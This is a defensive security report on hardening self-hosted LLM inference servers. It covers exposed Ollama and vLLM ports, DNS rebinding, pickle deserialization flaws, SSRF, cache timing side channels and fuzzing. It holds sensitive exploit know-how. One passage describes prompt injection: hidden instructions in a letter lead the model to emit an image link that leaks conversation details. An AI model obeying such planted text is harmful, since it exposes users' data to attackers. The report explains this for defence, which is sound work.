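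The choice of ports and search tools explains other differences. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, a separate survey of all 65,535 TCP ports, found about 10,600 servers, more than a quarter of which were not on Ollama's usual port. Only about 1,500 answered at least one of two test prompts, so a reachable server doesn't always have a model ready to use.

Cisco used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find just over 1,100 Ollama servers, about 20% of which hosted models open to unauthorised use. When insecurestack repeated the search in April 2026 for *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, it found more than 25,000 servers, compared with 1,139 in September 2025. Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama between the two searches, so the number of servers probably grew much less than 22-fold.

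ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* gives an even higher figure of more than 300,000, but it relies on a news article. The SentinelLABS and LeakIX figures are more useful because each comes from the organisation that ran the scan.

The counts also suggest different things about who runs the exposed servers. LeakIX found about 4,100 of its servers, a third of the total, at four hosting companies, and concluded that these weren't hobby projects. A single-day count favours rented servers that run around the clock, while a ten-month count picks up many home computers that were online for an evening. An organisation can easily have a server in either group if an employee sets one up for testing and forgets it.

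Almost half of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study advertised tool calling, which means that a model can produce a request for a tool. The researchers consider this the most serious risk, but that probably overstates the danger, because another program has to execute the request and a scan of Ollama alone can't show whether such a program exists.

None of these scans covers vLLM or SGLang, and none can detect servers open only to an internal network. Even if the agency appears in none of them, any of its 300 employees, or malware on one of their laptops, could still reach the engine directly.

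### Why localhost is not enough

Listening on 127.0.0.1 keeps other machines from connecting, but a browser on the same machine still can, and browsers run scripts from websites their users don't control.

Browsers normally prevent a script on one site from reading replies from another. They decide what counts as the same site mainly by the domain name. An attack called DNS rebinding changes the machine behind the name:

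1. A developer running a local AI service opens a web page on the attacker's domain. The attacker's name server gives the address of the attacker's web server and marks this answer as valid for only a few seconds.
2. The browser loads the page and starts its script.
3. The script waits, then sends another request to the same domain. The browser looks up the name again, and this time the answer is 127.0.0.1.
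4. The browser connects to the service on the developer's own machine. Because the domain name hasn't changed, it lets the script read the reply and send more requests.

Ray, which vLLM can use to spread work over several machines, was vulnerable to this (CVE-2025-62593, CVSS score 9.4). Ray runs programs that its users submit, so an attacker who can send it requests can run code. Its developers had added a defence against requests from browsers. *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Paganini, 2026) explains that Ray checked for the word "Mozilla" at the start of the User-Agent, a line in which a browser identifies itself. Scripts in some browsers can change that line, which let their requests get past the check. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw.

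On 17 August 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. That leaves little time to find Ray, which Field Effect considers difficult because Ray usually comes as a Python package inside another project. Field Effect recommends searching developers' machines, containers and cloud systems as well as the obvious servers.

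Public evidence of successful attacks is weaker than one might expect from the deadline. The RondoDox botnet tried to exploit the flaw, but GajShield reports that the security company Bitsight noticed an error in its method. The botnet sent a User-Agent that began with "Mozilla", which Ray's old check blocked, so those attempts probably failed. CISA may have had evidence of other attacks. Organisations running an old version of Ray still have no reason to wait for more proof, since the upgrade is available.

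Ollama has had the same problem. Malware Patrol lists a DNS rebinding flaw in versions before 0.1.29. In August 2026, researchers reached Ollama through NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that they also made lasting changes to the model's behaviour. NVIDIA has patched the NemoClaw flaw.

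A service can block DNS rebinding attacks by checking the Host header, the line in each request that gives the domain name the browser asked for. After rebinding, the header still contains the attacker's domain, and a script can't change it. A local service that accepts only `localhost` and `127.0.0.1` there will therefore reject the request. Requiring a key also works, as long as the browser doesn't attach it automatically.

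Malicious web pages pose little danger on the agency's model servers, where nobody should be browsing the web, but they pose more on administrators' laptops. To test something quickly, administrators commonly forward a server's port to their laptop through an SSH tunnel, which makes the engine available at the laptop's localhost address. A malicious page open in the laptop's browser could then reach the engine until the administrator closes the tunnel.

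### When a proxy makes every visitor look local

Putting a reverse proxy in front of the server, as is usually advised, can expose the server if it trusts local requests. GPUStack, an open-source manager for clusters of GPU machines, treated any request from the local machine as coming from its administrator. If an operator ran nginx on the same machine, nginx forwarded outside requests from 127.0.0.1, so GPUStack gave every visitor administrator rights.

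Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) describes a second route, in which a caller adds a header with a false local address. Making the proxy remove that header wouldn't have fixed the flaw for operators who ran the proxy on the same machine as the server, because ordinary requests already looked local.

The GPUStack project published the flaw on 31 July 2026 along with a fix in version 2.2.0. At least one attacker exploited it on a server running version 2.1.1, registering a custom engine that opened a remote command line. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 9 November, 101 days after the advisory, and again set a three-day deadline. Suriq recommends version 2.2.2 because of a separate serious flaw in GPUStack's single sign-on.

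GPUStack workers also had an open port that didn't require a login. According to VulnCheck's *GPUStack Unauthenticated Information Disclosure via Worker Endpoints*, in versions up to 2.2.1, anyone who could reach a worker machine directly could read its logs, including prompts and completions. Even a correctly configured proxy in front of the main server wouldn't have prevented this.

Before installing a proxy, the administrator should therefore check whether the software behind it gives local requests extra rights. A simple test is to send a request without credentials through the finished proxy and see whether the server accepts it.

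### Why the internal channels exist

A large model may not fit on one GPU, so engines can split each layer across several GPUs, which is called tensor parallelism. Each GPU calculates part of the result, and the GPUs must combine their parts before continuing, normally twice per layer. At that rate, a model with 80 layers requires 160 exchanges for every token.

If a security check added 0.1 milliseconds to each exchange, every token would take 16 milliseconds longer. That would slow an answer from 30 tokens per second to about 20, which is why developers are reluctant to add anything to these channels.

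Some organisations also use one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate answers. This setup, called disaggregated serving, stops a long prompt from delaying everyone else's answers. The first group has to send its KV cache to the second. For the 10,000-token conversation in the earlier example, the cache is about 3 GiB, which takes roughly a quarter of a second to send over a 100-gigabit network.

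PyTorch's component for this kind of communication, `torch.distributed`, accepts connections from anywhere, sends messages unencrypted and has no authorisation, for performance reasons. Performance is a convincing reason to omit encryption, which has to process every byte, but a less convincing reason to omit authentication, because two machines could check each other's identity once when they connect and then exchange data at full speed. The habits of research computing probably explain the missing protections as much as performance does, since these tools were developed on closed clusters where everyone on the network was a colleague.

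vLLM's processes use the PyTorch channel to find each other, even on a single machine. When vLLM sets up the connection over TCP, PyTorch opens a small coordination server that listens on every network interface by default. The agency's servers have four GPUs each, so this may apply to them even though the servers never exchange model data. Setting vLLM's web server to 127.0.0.1 doesn't close the coordination server's port.

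### How ShadowMQ spread

Many of these channels use ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. Its Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and uses pickle to turn it back into a Python object. Pickle can run code while reading data, as with the malicious model files, so anyone who can send such a message can take over the program that receives it.

Oligo Security found this combination in inference software from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Modular, as well as in vLLM and SGLang. It named the pattern ShadowMQ in 2025. BeyondMachines traces it to Meta's Llama framework, where the flaw was numbered CVE-2024-50050. Developers had copied whole files, including the unsafe line, from one project to another.

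Copying code is normal in open source and often sensible, because tested code tends to have fewer bugs than new code. But a fix to the original doesn't update the copies, and an administrator who follows only one project's advisories may not learn that another project has the same fault.

Similar flaws have continued to appear, though not every case below involves copied code:

- vLLM's connection to Mooncake, a system for moving the KV cache between machines, used pickle over ZeroMQ sockets that listened on all interfaces, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) describes.
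- LightLLM passed data from an unauthenticated web connection straight to pickle when it ran in disaggregated mode, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026), published in February.
- SGLang had two such flaws in version 0.5.9, which Orca Security describes. A third followed in July, in a backup component for models split into specialised parts, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026). All three required the operator to switch on an optional feature.
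- KTransformers, another inference project, opened a ZeroMQ socket with pickle on all interfaces. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) lists a fix in the source code.
- LMDeploy used `recv_pyobj()` between the machines of a disaggregated setup until version 0.16.0.

The LMDeploy flaw shows how type checks and blocks on incoming connections can fail. According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, the program checked the received object's type only after pickle had finished reading it, by which time any malicious code had already run. The attacker also didn't need to reach the ZeroMQ socket, because a web request without a login could make the engine connect to a machine the attacker chose and fetch the malicious message from it. Blocking incoming connections to the ZeroMQ port wouldn't have stopped this, but blocking the web address that accepted the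 request or restricting the server's outgoing traffic would have.

Version 0.16.0 didn't solve every problem with these routes. On 26 November 2026, OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy 0.9.0 through 0.18.0* (2026) described another distributed-serving route that accepts requests without a login. An attacker can use it to fill the server's memory, though not to run code. An operator who uses LMDeploy on one machine should block everything under `/distserve` at the proxy.

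### LMCache: safe by default, unsafe in the example

LMCache is an add-on that stores the KV cache outside the engine so several workers can share it. It can run inside a vLLM process, where it opens no extra port, or as a separate server that workers contact through ZeroMQ. In October 2026, JFrog disclosed that the separate server read part of each message with pickle before checking the message's type (CVE-2026-105192, CVSS score 9.8).

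The LMCache server listened only on localhost by default. But The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) points out that the project's own Kubernetes example made it listen on every interface, and that the official container ran it as root. Administrators often start from such an example because it works immediately. Someone who had read about the default and then used the example would have wrongly believed that their server accepted only local connections.

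The flaw had no fix when JFrog published it on 7 October, but OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) now lists version 0.5.6 as the first safe release, with an advisory dated 16 October. The developers replaced pickle with a format that accepts only listed types of data, changed the examples to use localhost, and stopped running the containers as root. They also changed the message format, so operators should upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

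A firewall gave only partial protection during those nine days, because any machine that could still connect could also run code. Separate reports from one GitHub account allege that LMCache also let callers read other users' cached data without a login. The maintainers hadn't confirmed these reports when The Hacker News wrote about them.

### llama.cpp: a component its developers advise against

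llama.cpp can spread a model over several machines with an optional program called the RPC server, which listens on port 50052 and has no authentication. RPC stands for remote procedure call, a way for one program to run functions in another over a network. Users who run llama.cpp on one machine and have never started this program aren't affected by its flaws.

The latest of them, CVE-2026-137567, also has a fix. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that it affects builds b11450 to b12657 and was fixed in b12658, released on 24 November. A client can ask the RPC server to copy data into a tensor. The server normally checks that the destination lies within the memory reserved for it, but skipped this check if the tensor had no elements. An attacker could therefore make the server write outside that memory, and possibly run code. As of 26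 November, ThreatRoundup (2026), in *CVE-2026-137567*, had found no public attack code and no entry in CISA's catalogue.

The same program has had a series of similar flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes one in which the server skipped its checks when a different field was zero. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) describes another in which the server kept using memory it had already released. Builds b8492 and b8585 fix these two flaws.

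Two more reports received less attention. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) and Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* both note that GitHub automatically closed the original report of each flaw after some time without a response. Debian also lists its own llama.cpp packages as vulnerable to the second flaw. Even the newest build may therefore not fix both.

The developers describe the RPC server as "fragile and insecure" in their documentation. According to GitHub's *GHSA-j8rj-fmpv-wcxw*, the project's security policy is that users should not run it and that flaws in it are not treated as vulnerabilities. The program still comes with the official build system, and some organisations use it in production. If a model doesn't fit on one machine, a smaller or more heavily compressed model on llama.cpp, or an engine meant for several machines, is a better choice than the RPC server. An organisation that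 uses it anyway should do so only on a network where it trusts every machine completely.

### Closing the ports

The agency's two servers work independently, so it can block all outside access to each machine's internal channels. It can set up the rest as follows.

1. List the listening ports with `ss -ltnp` while the model is running, since some ports open only after the engine has started. The administrators should be able to explain every entry.
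2. Set vLLM's web server to 127.0.0.1 and put a small reverse proxy on the same machine. The proxy passes `/v1/chat/completions` and `/v1/models` and rejects every other address.
3. Configure the proxy to accept only the gateway. The gateway can prove its identity with a certificate, in addition to the key that vLLM checks.
4. Encrypt the connections from staff computers to the gateway and from the gateway to the two servers with TLS, the method that secure websites use. Without it, anyone who can record the traffic can read the letters and copy the keys.
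5. Set the firewall to reject all incoming connections except those on a short list.

The extra proxy is still needed with a gateway in place, because the gateway holds the keys to the engine and runs a lot of its own code, which can be compromised, as the LiteLLM attacks showed. With the proxy, an attacker who takes over the gateway can still send prompts to the model, but can't pause the engine or replace its weights.

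TLS adds little delay to an answer that takes several seconds. The main burden is renewing certificates, because an expired one stops the service for all 300 users. The agency should automate renewal and set up an alert for failures. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* also recommends TLS for production. vLLM can provide TLS directly if an organisation doesn't want a proxy, but the organisation then has to block the unprotected addresses somewhere else.

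For the agency's model servers, the firewall rules might look like this:

| Port | Used by | Who may connect |
|---|---|---|
| 443 | The reverse proxy | The gateway |
| 22 | Remote administration | The administrators' computers |
| 8000 | vLLM's web server | Programs on the same machine |
| 14579, 29500 | vLLM's internal channels | Programs on the same machine |
| 5555 | LMCache, if installed | Programs on the same machine |
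| 11434, 50052 | Ollama, llama.cpp's RPC server | Nobody, neither should be running |
| All others | | Nobody from outside |

The last row matters most because software can choose some of its ports at startup and an upgrade can introduce new ones, so a list of blocked ports will eventually miss one. The rules also have to cover IPv6, the newer address system, because a server that is closed on its IPv4 address can still be open on its IPv6 address. Containers need a separate check because Docker adds its own firewall rules when an administrator publishes a container's port, and these can let traffic past a simpler firewall tool on the same machine.

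A ministry that spreads one large model over several machines can't block the internal channels between those machines, so it needs to put the channels on a separate network, with its own network cards and a switch that isn't connected to the office network. GPU clusters often already have such a network, for speed. The administrators should set `VLLM_HOST_IP` to each machine's address on that network, since vLLM's documentation advises against relying on the default, and keep any Ray ports on it too.

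The channels still have no passwords on a separate network, so one compromised machine there can attack all the others. Backup servers and developers' test machines therefore shouldn't be on it. If the organisation can't separate the network physically, it can encrypt the traffic between the machines with a virtual private network. It should measure the effect on speed first, because encryption may make tensor parallelism too slow to be useful.

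### Testing from outside

A reviewer can't tell from a configuration file whether the firewall works. A port scanner such as nmap tries to connect to each port and reports which ones answer. The reviewer should scan all 65,535 TCP ports, on both IPv4 and IPv6, from several places:

- From the internet, the model servers shouldn't answer at all.
- From an ordinary employee's computer, they shouldn't answer either. Only the gateway and the chat page should.
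- From the gateway, port 443 should be the only open port on each model server.
- From an administrator's computer, only port 22 should be open.

The scans should run while the model is loaded. The one from the employee's computer is the most likely to find an open port, because many organisations protect the edge of their network carefully but let the machines inside it reach one another.

The reviewer should then send a few requests through the proxy. A request for `/v1/models` without a key should fail, as should a request with an unknown domain in the Host header. Requests for `/version` and `/is_paused` should fail even with a valid key, because the proxy shouldn't forward those paths. These two requests are harmless if they get through, whereas testing with `/pause` might stop everyone's work.

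These tests take an afternoon the first time and can then run automatically. The agency should repeat them after every upgrade and network change. It should also scan its office network for port 11434 every month, since an employee can install Ollama and open it to colleagues in a few minutes. The scan will miss an Ollama server on another port, so a list of software installed on staff computers is a useful second check.

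If a scan finds an exposed server, the administrators should first close the port, then save whatever logs exist, find out how long the port was open, and check which known flaws affected the server's version. If any of those flaws allowed remote code execution, they should rebuild the server and replace its credentials, as they would after installing a malicious package. An Ollama server without a proxy probably has no record of past requests, so the agency would have to assume that strangers had used it.

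## Handling hostile requests and keeping users apart

Closing the ports doesn't stop attackers who have a valid key. At the agency, such an attacker could be a curious colleague, someone with a stolen password, or malware on a caseworker's laptop. The gateway forwards their requests like anyone else's. Some of these requests attack the server itself, and others exploit the fact that 300 people share its memory and computing time.

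### Image links that reach the internal network

Some models accept images as well as text. A request can contain the image itself or a web address from which the server fetches it. Accepting a web address lets the caller choose where the server connects. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker uses this to make the server contact addresses that the attacker can't reach directly.

Before version 0.12.3, LMDeploy fetched any web address it received. GCVE's *LMDeploy has Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) via Vision-Language Image Loading* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, traces the flaw (CVE-2026-33626) to a function that didn't check whether an address was internal. LMDeploy also listened on every network interface and required no key by default. Anyone who could reach it could submit an image request pointing to 169.254.169.254, the address where cloud providers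 supply a machine with its own credentials.

According to the advisory, the attacker would receive those credentials, but its demonstration shows only that the server makes the request. Credentials arrive as text, which an image decoder normally rejects, so the attacker could read them only if the error message or the model's answer included them. Even an error message with no details may show the attacker whether a program is listening at that address.

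Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes such an attack on a honeypot, a decoy server on which the security company ran a vulnerable version. The attack began on 22 April, 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main list. One sender made ten requests within eight minutes, trying to reach the cloud credentials, a Redis database, LMDeploy's routes for distributed serving, several other local ports, and an outside service that would show whether the server could reach the internet.

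LMDeploy had published the advisory in its own repository on 18 April, so an attacker who followed the project had about three and a half days. Sysdig counts from the main list because advisories in individual repositories are hard to search. No attack code was public, but the advisory named the faulty file and the missing check, which Sysdig considers enough for a commercial language model to write an exploit. The attack shows that checking advisories once a week is too slow, although a single attack on a decoy doesn't show how many real servers were attacked.

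The fix made LMDeploy reject internal addresses, but such checks are hard to get right. OSV's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* (2026), published in July, explains that LMDeploy checked only the first address, so an attacker could submit a harmless address that redirected the server to an internal one. The code suggested in the original advisory has another gap. It looks up the domain name and checks the result, but the download looks up the name again, so an attacker can change the answer between the two lookups, as in DNS rebinding.

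vLLM has had similar flaws. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* describes how a caller could make vLLM contact other services in its cluster, for example to report false figures about the KV cache. vLLM now has an optional list of permitted domains, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* describes a way past that too. vLLM checked a parsed copy of the address and then passed the original text to the download function. If the two parsers interpreted an address differently, vLLM could approve one host and contact another.

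Most organisations don't need image links, because the chat page can put the image itself in the request. Those that do should list the permitted domains with `--allowed-media-domains` and turn off redirects with `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0`. Sysdig also recommends requiring the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, which gives credentials only to callers with a token that a simple image download can't obtain. If a check fails, firewall rules for outgoing traffic can still block the request.

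### Files that attack their decoder

Media is still a risk when links are blocked, because the server has to decode any file included in a request. The vLLM video flaw mentioned earlier, CVE-2026-22778, combined two bugs.

The first bug revealed where vLLM kept its data in memory. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which addresses to target. When vLLM received an invalid image, its error message included the address of an internal object. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* estimates that this leak reduced the number of possible locations from four billion to about eight.

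The second bug was in a decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that some videos use. Video files often store brightness at full resolution but colour at half the width and height. A malicious file could make the decoder write the brightness data into memory reserved for colour. GCVE's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026) gives the example of a 150 × 64 image, which has 9,600 bytes of brightness data, while the memory reserved for colour holds only 2,400. The other 7,200 bytes overwrote whatever came next in memory, and an attacker who knew the addresses could use this to run commands.

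The flaw affected servers running a video model on vLLM versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. vLLM's API key didn't prevent the attack, because the unprotected `/invocations` endpoint accepted the same videos. A proxy that blocked this endpoint would have stopped attackers without an account, but not those with an ordinary one.

OpenCV, the library vLLM used to read videos, came with its own copy of the faulty decoder, so updating only the operating system's copy would have left the server vulnerable. The agency should also have its gateway replace detailed engine errors with a short message and a reference number. Administrators can find the original error in the log, but users will have a harder time solving problems themselves.

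An organisation that needs to accept images can decode them in a separate program with no passwords or network access, save them again in a simple format, and pass only the new file to the engine. An attacker who takes over the decoder then finds little worth stealing. The administrators have one more program to maintain, and each image takes slightly longer to process.

### Small requests with large costs

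A request can also stop the service by using up its resources. To help prevent this, vLLM by default limits a media download to 256 MB, an image to about 179 million pixels and an audio file to ten minutes. An image at the limit takes about 680 MB of memory after decoding, so ten at once need nearly 7 GB. A scanned A4 page at 300 dots per inch has 8.7 million pixels, so an office that uses images only for scanned letters could lower the image limit to 20 million pixels.

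If the operator allows it, vLLM also accepts embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses internally to represent text or images. A caller can send them in a compact form, giving only the non-zero values and the full size. A few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes, so vLLM now checks the given size before expanding the data.

Before version 0.26.0, vLLM had a gap in a related check for malformed embeddings. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-73557*, vLLM could process several parts of one request at once, and these parts shared a single on/off setting for the check, so one part could turn it off while another still needed it. The agency doesn't need to accept embeddings in requests and should leave that feature off.

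The parameter `n` sets how many alternative answers the engine generates for one prompt. vLLM allows up to 16,384 by default. At 1,000 tokens per answer, a request for that many would require 16.4 million tokens, which would take about 55 minutes on a server that generates 5,000 tokens per second for all users combined. The operator can set a lower limit with `VLLM_MAX_N_SEQUENCES`, and the vLLM project suggests a value such as 64 or 128 for public services. The agency's chat page shows one answer at a time, so its limit can be 1.

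Structured output can take a lot of computation before the model generates anything. The caller supplies a schema, which describes the required fields, or a regular expression, which is a search pattern. Some engines convert either one into a table of states and use the current state to determine which tokens may come next.

A short pattern can require a huge table. Suppose a pattern accepts any sequence of the letters a and b in which the 20th letter from the end is an a. The sequence could end after any letter, so a program that reads it once from left to right has to keep track of which of the last 20 letters were a's. The table therefore needs 2^20 states, or about a million. Changing 20 to 30 in the pattern raises this to about a billion.

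Not every engine builds the whole table in advance, but vLLM has had a flaw that let a pattern hang the engine, and deeply nested schemas crashed llama.cpp in the LIMA study. The agency's chat page needs neither schemas nor patterns. If another internal application does, the administrators can store an approved schema at the gateway and let the application refer to it by name. The application's developers then have to ask the administrators for any change to the schema.

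The gateway can prevent most of these attacks by copying only permitted fields into a new request: the model name, the text messages, the temperature (which controls how much the answers vary) and the maximum answer length. Blocking known dangerous parameters instead is less safe, because the next engine version may add another.

### Treating the model's output as untrusted

The engine also parses the model's output, which a citizen's letter can influence. A parser for tool calls, such as the faulty one for Qwen3-Coder, should therefore accept only known tool names, check the type and length of each argument, and never execute the text as code. The agency doesn't use tools, so it can leave automatic tool choice off and avoid running the parser.

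The chat page also has to treat the model's answers as untrusted. Hidden instructions in a letter could make the model include an image link whose address contains details from the conversation. If the chat page loads images automatically, the caseworker's browser sends those details to the attacker's server. The page should not load outside images and should show any HTML in an answer as plain text. A reviewer can ask the model to repeat an image link that points to a test server, then check that the server receives no request.

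### How response times reveal other people's text

Many requests start with the same text. The agency's chat page might put the same 480 tokens of instructions before every conversation, and each follow-up request includes the conversation so far. With prefix caching, the engine keeps KV cache blocks after a request ends and reuses them when another request starts with the same text.

The engine labels each block with a hash calculated from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. A block therefore matches only if all the text before it matches too. When a request arrives, the engine compares the request's hashes with the stored ones in order and reuses the stored blocks up to the first mismatch.

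Reusing blocks shortens the time to first token, which is the wait between sending a request and receiving the start of the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the server needs 40 ms for fixed work and 0.2 ms for each token it can't take from the cache:

time to first token = 40 ms + 0.2 ms × (number of uncached tokens).

The personnel department starts each disciplinary case by pasting in a 320-token form, with the employee's name in the first line and standard legal text after it. A colleague who has the blank form wants to know who is under investigation, so she enters a name, sends the form to the model and asks for a one-word answer.

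| Name on the form | Cached tokens | Uncached tokens | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has sent this form recently | 480 | 320 | 104 ms |
| Personnel has just sent the same form | 784 | 16 | 43 ms |

The colleague never sees the personnel department's conversation, but a fast reply suggests that someone recently sent a form with that name. Turning off streaming, so that the whole answer arrives at once, wouldn't prevent this, because a one-word answer is complete almost as soon as it starts.

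In practice, the attack is harder than it looks from the table. Network delays and other users' requests add noise, and the gateway may send her request to the server that personnel didn't use. She also gets only one useful measurement per name while the form stays in the cache, because her own request stores the form there and makes any repeat fast. But trying each of the 300 employees' names once would take only a few minutes.

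GCVE's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* (2025) reports tests of this leak, CVE-2025-46570, on a compressed 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers measured how well response times separated cached from uncached prompts using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cached prompt gets a faster reply than a randomly chosen uncached one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A one-token match scored 0.571, which the advisory calls reasonable but is barely better than chance. An eight-token match scored 0.99, which is close to certainty.

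The tests used vLLM 0.5.1 with the block size reduced to two tokens. With blocks of 16 tokens, an attacker has to guess all 16 correctly before the timing changes, so reconstructing an unknown letter word by word is impractical. The larger blocks hardly protect a standard form where only the name is unknown. The advisory rates the flaw as low severity, which seems reasonable for most servers but too low for one where staff discuss their colleagues.

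Some engines can also report the number of cached tokens with each answer, which reveals the same information without any timing. The agency should leave that option off or have the gateway remove the number.

### Cache salts and what they cost

vLLM 0.9.0 fixed the leak by adding cache salts. A salt is an extra value in the request that the engine includes in the first block's hash. All later hashes depend on the first, so requests with different salts don't share cached blocks.

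Salts are optional, so upgrading alone doesn't separate users. The agency's gateway has to add a secret random salt to each request, with a different salt for each group of users, and discard any salt the request already contains. Otherwise, the colleague could send the personnel department's salt herself if she learned it.

The cost depends on how much text the groups share. In the example, the 480 tokens of instructions take 96 ms to process. They fill 30 cache blocks, which take up 150 MiB at the 5 MiB per block calculated earlier. With separate salts, the engine needs a copy for each group:

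| Salt | Copies of the instructions | Memory if all stay in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 1 | 150 MiB |
| One for each of ten departments | 10 | 1.5 GiB |
| One for each of 300 users | 300 | 44 GiB |

The first request in each group takes an extra 96 ms, and so does the first one after the engine removes that group's copy to free memory. Hardly anyone would notice this delay. But if every conversation started with a 10,000-token handbook, each copy would take two seconds to process and about 3 GiB to store, so separate salts for 300 users would be impractical.

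Department salts are a sensible compromise for the agency, though people in the same department could still test guesses about one another's prompts. Follow-up questions stay fast because they have the same salt as the rest of the conversation. Turning prefix caching off would remove the leak, but the engine would then have to reprocess a 10,000-token conversation for every new question, which takes about two seconds.

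### When the engine uses the wrong user's data

Salts don't prevent bugs that make the engine use the wrong data. For example, two different texts can get the same hash, which is called a hash collision. The engine then answers a user with cached results from the other text.

This is very unlikely to happen by accident. With 64-bit hashes and a million stored blocks, the probability is roughly (10^6)² / 2^65, or 3 in 100 million. But an attacker who can predict the hashes can look for collisions in advance. The vLLM developer russellb (2025), in *[Core] Improve hash collision avoidance in prefix caching* warned that Python 3.12 had made this easier by giving the empty value `None` a constant hash. vLLM merged his fix in February 2025.

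SGLang has had a similar problem with images and other media. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-10775*, the proposed fix adds the data's dimensions and number type to the hash. Without the dimensions, a tall image and a wide one containing the same numbers could get the same hash. An attacker needs an account on the machine itself, and the fix was still awaiting acceptance when the flaw became public.

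NVD's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) describes another vLLM flaw, in versions before 0.27.0, that meant a request could receive part or all of another user's result from the same round of computation. vLLM calculated a position in GPU memory by multiplying a token's number in the round by twice the width of a layer. If the product was too large, it wrapped around, as in the GGUF example, and vLLM read another user's data. Cache salts wouldn't have helped, because the mistake happened during the computation.

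The flaw probably affected few ordinary servers. GPUs usually calculate such positions with 32 bits, so for a layer 28,672 numbers wide, the error would occur only after

2^32 / (2 × 28,672) ≈ 74,900 tokens

in one round. Most servers process far fewer than that at once. The agency should still ask Red Hat whether its build contains the fix, because the engine inside may be older than 0.27.0.

### GRIEF: testing with many valid requests at once

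Bugs like this can go unnoticed because most tests send one request at a time. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer for inference engines. A fuzzer generates many varied inputs and checks for failures. Each GRIEF input is a set of valid requests with exact start times, and can include cancellations and dropped connections. GRIEF runs these sets on a live server and keeps the ones that cause unusual delays, errors or cache activity. It then varies those by changing the timing, adding or removing events, or combining parts of different sets.

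A changed answer doesn't always mean there is a bug, because small rounding differences can change which token the model chooses. GRIEF therefore repeats suspicious runs under controlled conditions, with random choice switched off. If the answer changes again, it finds the first token that differs and calculates

Δ = log(probability of the new token) − log(probability of the original token),

using the probabilities from the repeated run. If the new token has a probability of 41% and the original 40%, Δ is only 0.02, and GRIEF treats the difference as harmless. If they are 90% and 0.1%, Δ is 6.8, and GRIEF reports a possible bug.

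Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang. To save time, they used a very small model with half a billion parameters. They report 15 potential flaws, of which developers confirmed ten and two received CVEs, but their summary table lists only 13:

| Type of flaw | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data or poor separation of requests | 5 | 2 | 7 |
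| Severe delays | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crashes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 10 |

To study corrupted answers, the researchers gave school maths problems to a larger model with eight billion parameters. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside an ordinary request and ten times alongside a request designed to trigger the bug. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits, then twice as many, then another 15. The model answered 87 when the problem ran alone, but consistently answered 63 alongside the trigger request, leaving out the first 24. The answer was fluent and the server reported no error, so a caseworker would have no reason to suspect a similar mistake in a summary.

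Zhao and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to contamination from another request's cached data. But when they tried three unrelated texts in the trigger request, the wrong answers stayed identical. If they had come from another user's text, changing that text should usually have changed them. The experiment therefore shows that one request can disturb another's answer, but not that text leaks between users. Zyz3366 (2026) goes further than this evidence in the original bug report, *Submit #801297*, warning that one user's conversation could appear word for word in another user's answer.

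The existence of this flaw, CVE-2026-7141, is disputed. GCVE's *vLLM KV Block kv_cache_interface.py has_mamba_layers uninitialized resource* (2026) notes that the proposed patch didn't work and includes a harmless explanation. vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, which can change the order of calculations and therefore the rounding. This would explain why the trigger's text made no difference.

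However, the answers stayed correct alongside an ordinary request, and GRIEF's probability check should have filtered out most rounding differences. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the ordinary request may have led to a different grouping than the trigger did. OSV's 2026 entry for the same flaw still marked it as disputed on 28 October. vLLM's `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` setting makes results independent of grouping, so if the wrong answers persisted with it on, rounding probably wouldn't be the cause.

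The evidence for the delay is stronger. Eight clients sent ordinary requests to vLLM and normally waited a median of 12.1 ms for the first token. Another client then sent valid but resource-intensive requests for 47 minutes, each starting only after the previous one had finished. During that time, only 16 of the ordinary requests received a first token, after a median of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no errors, and response times returned to normal after the attack.

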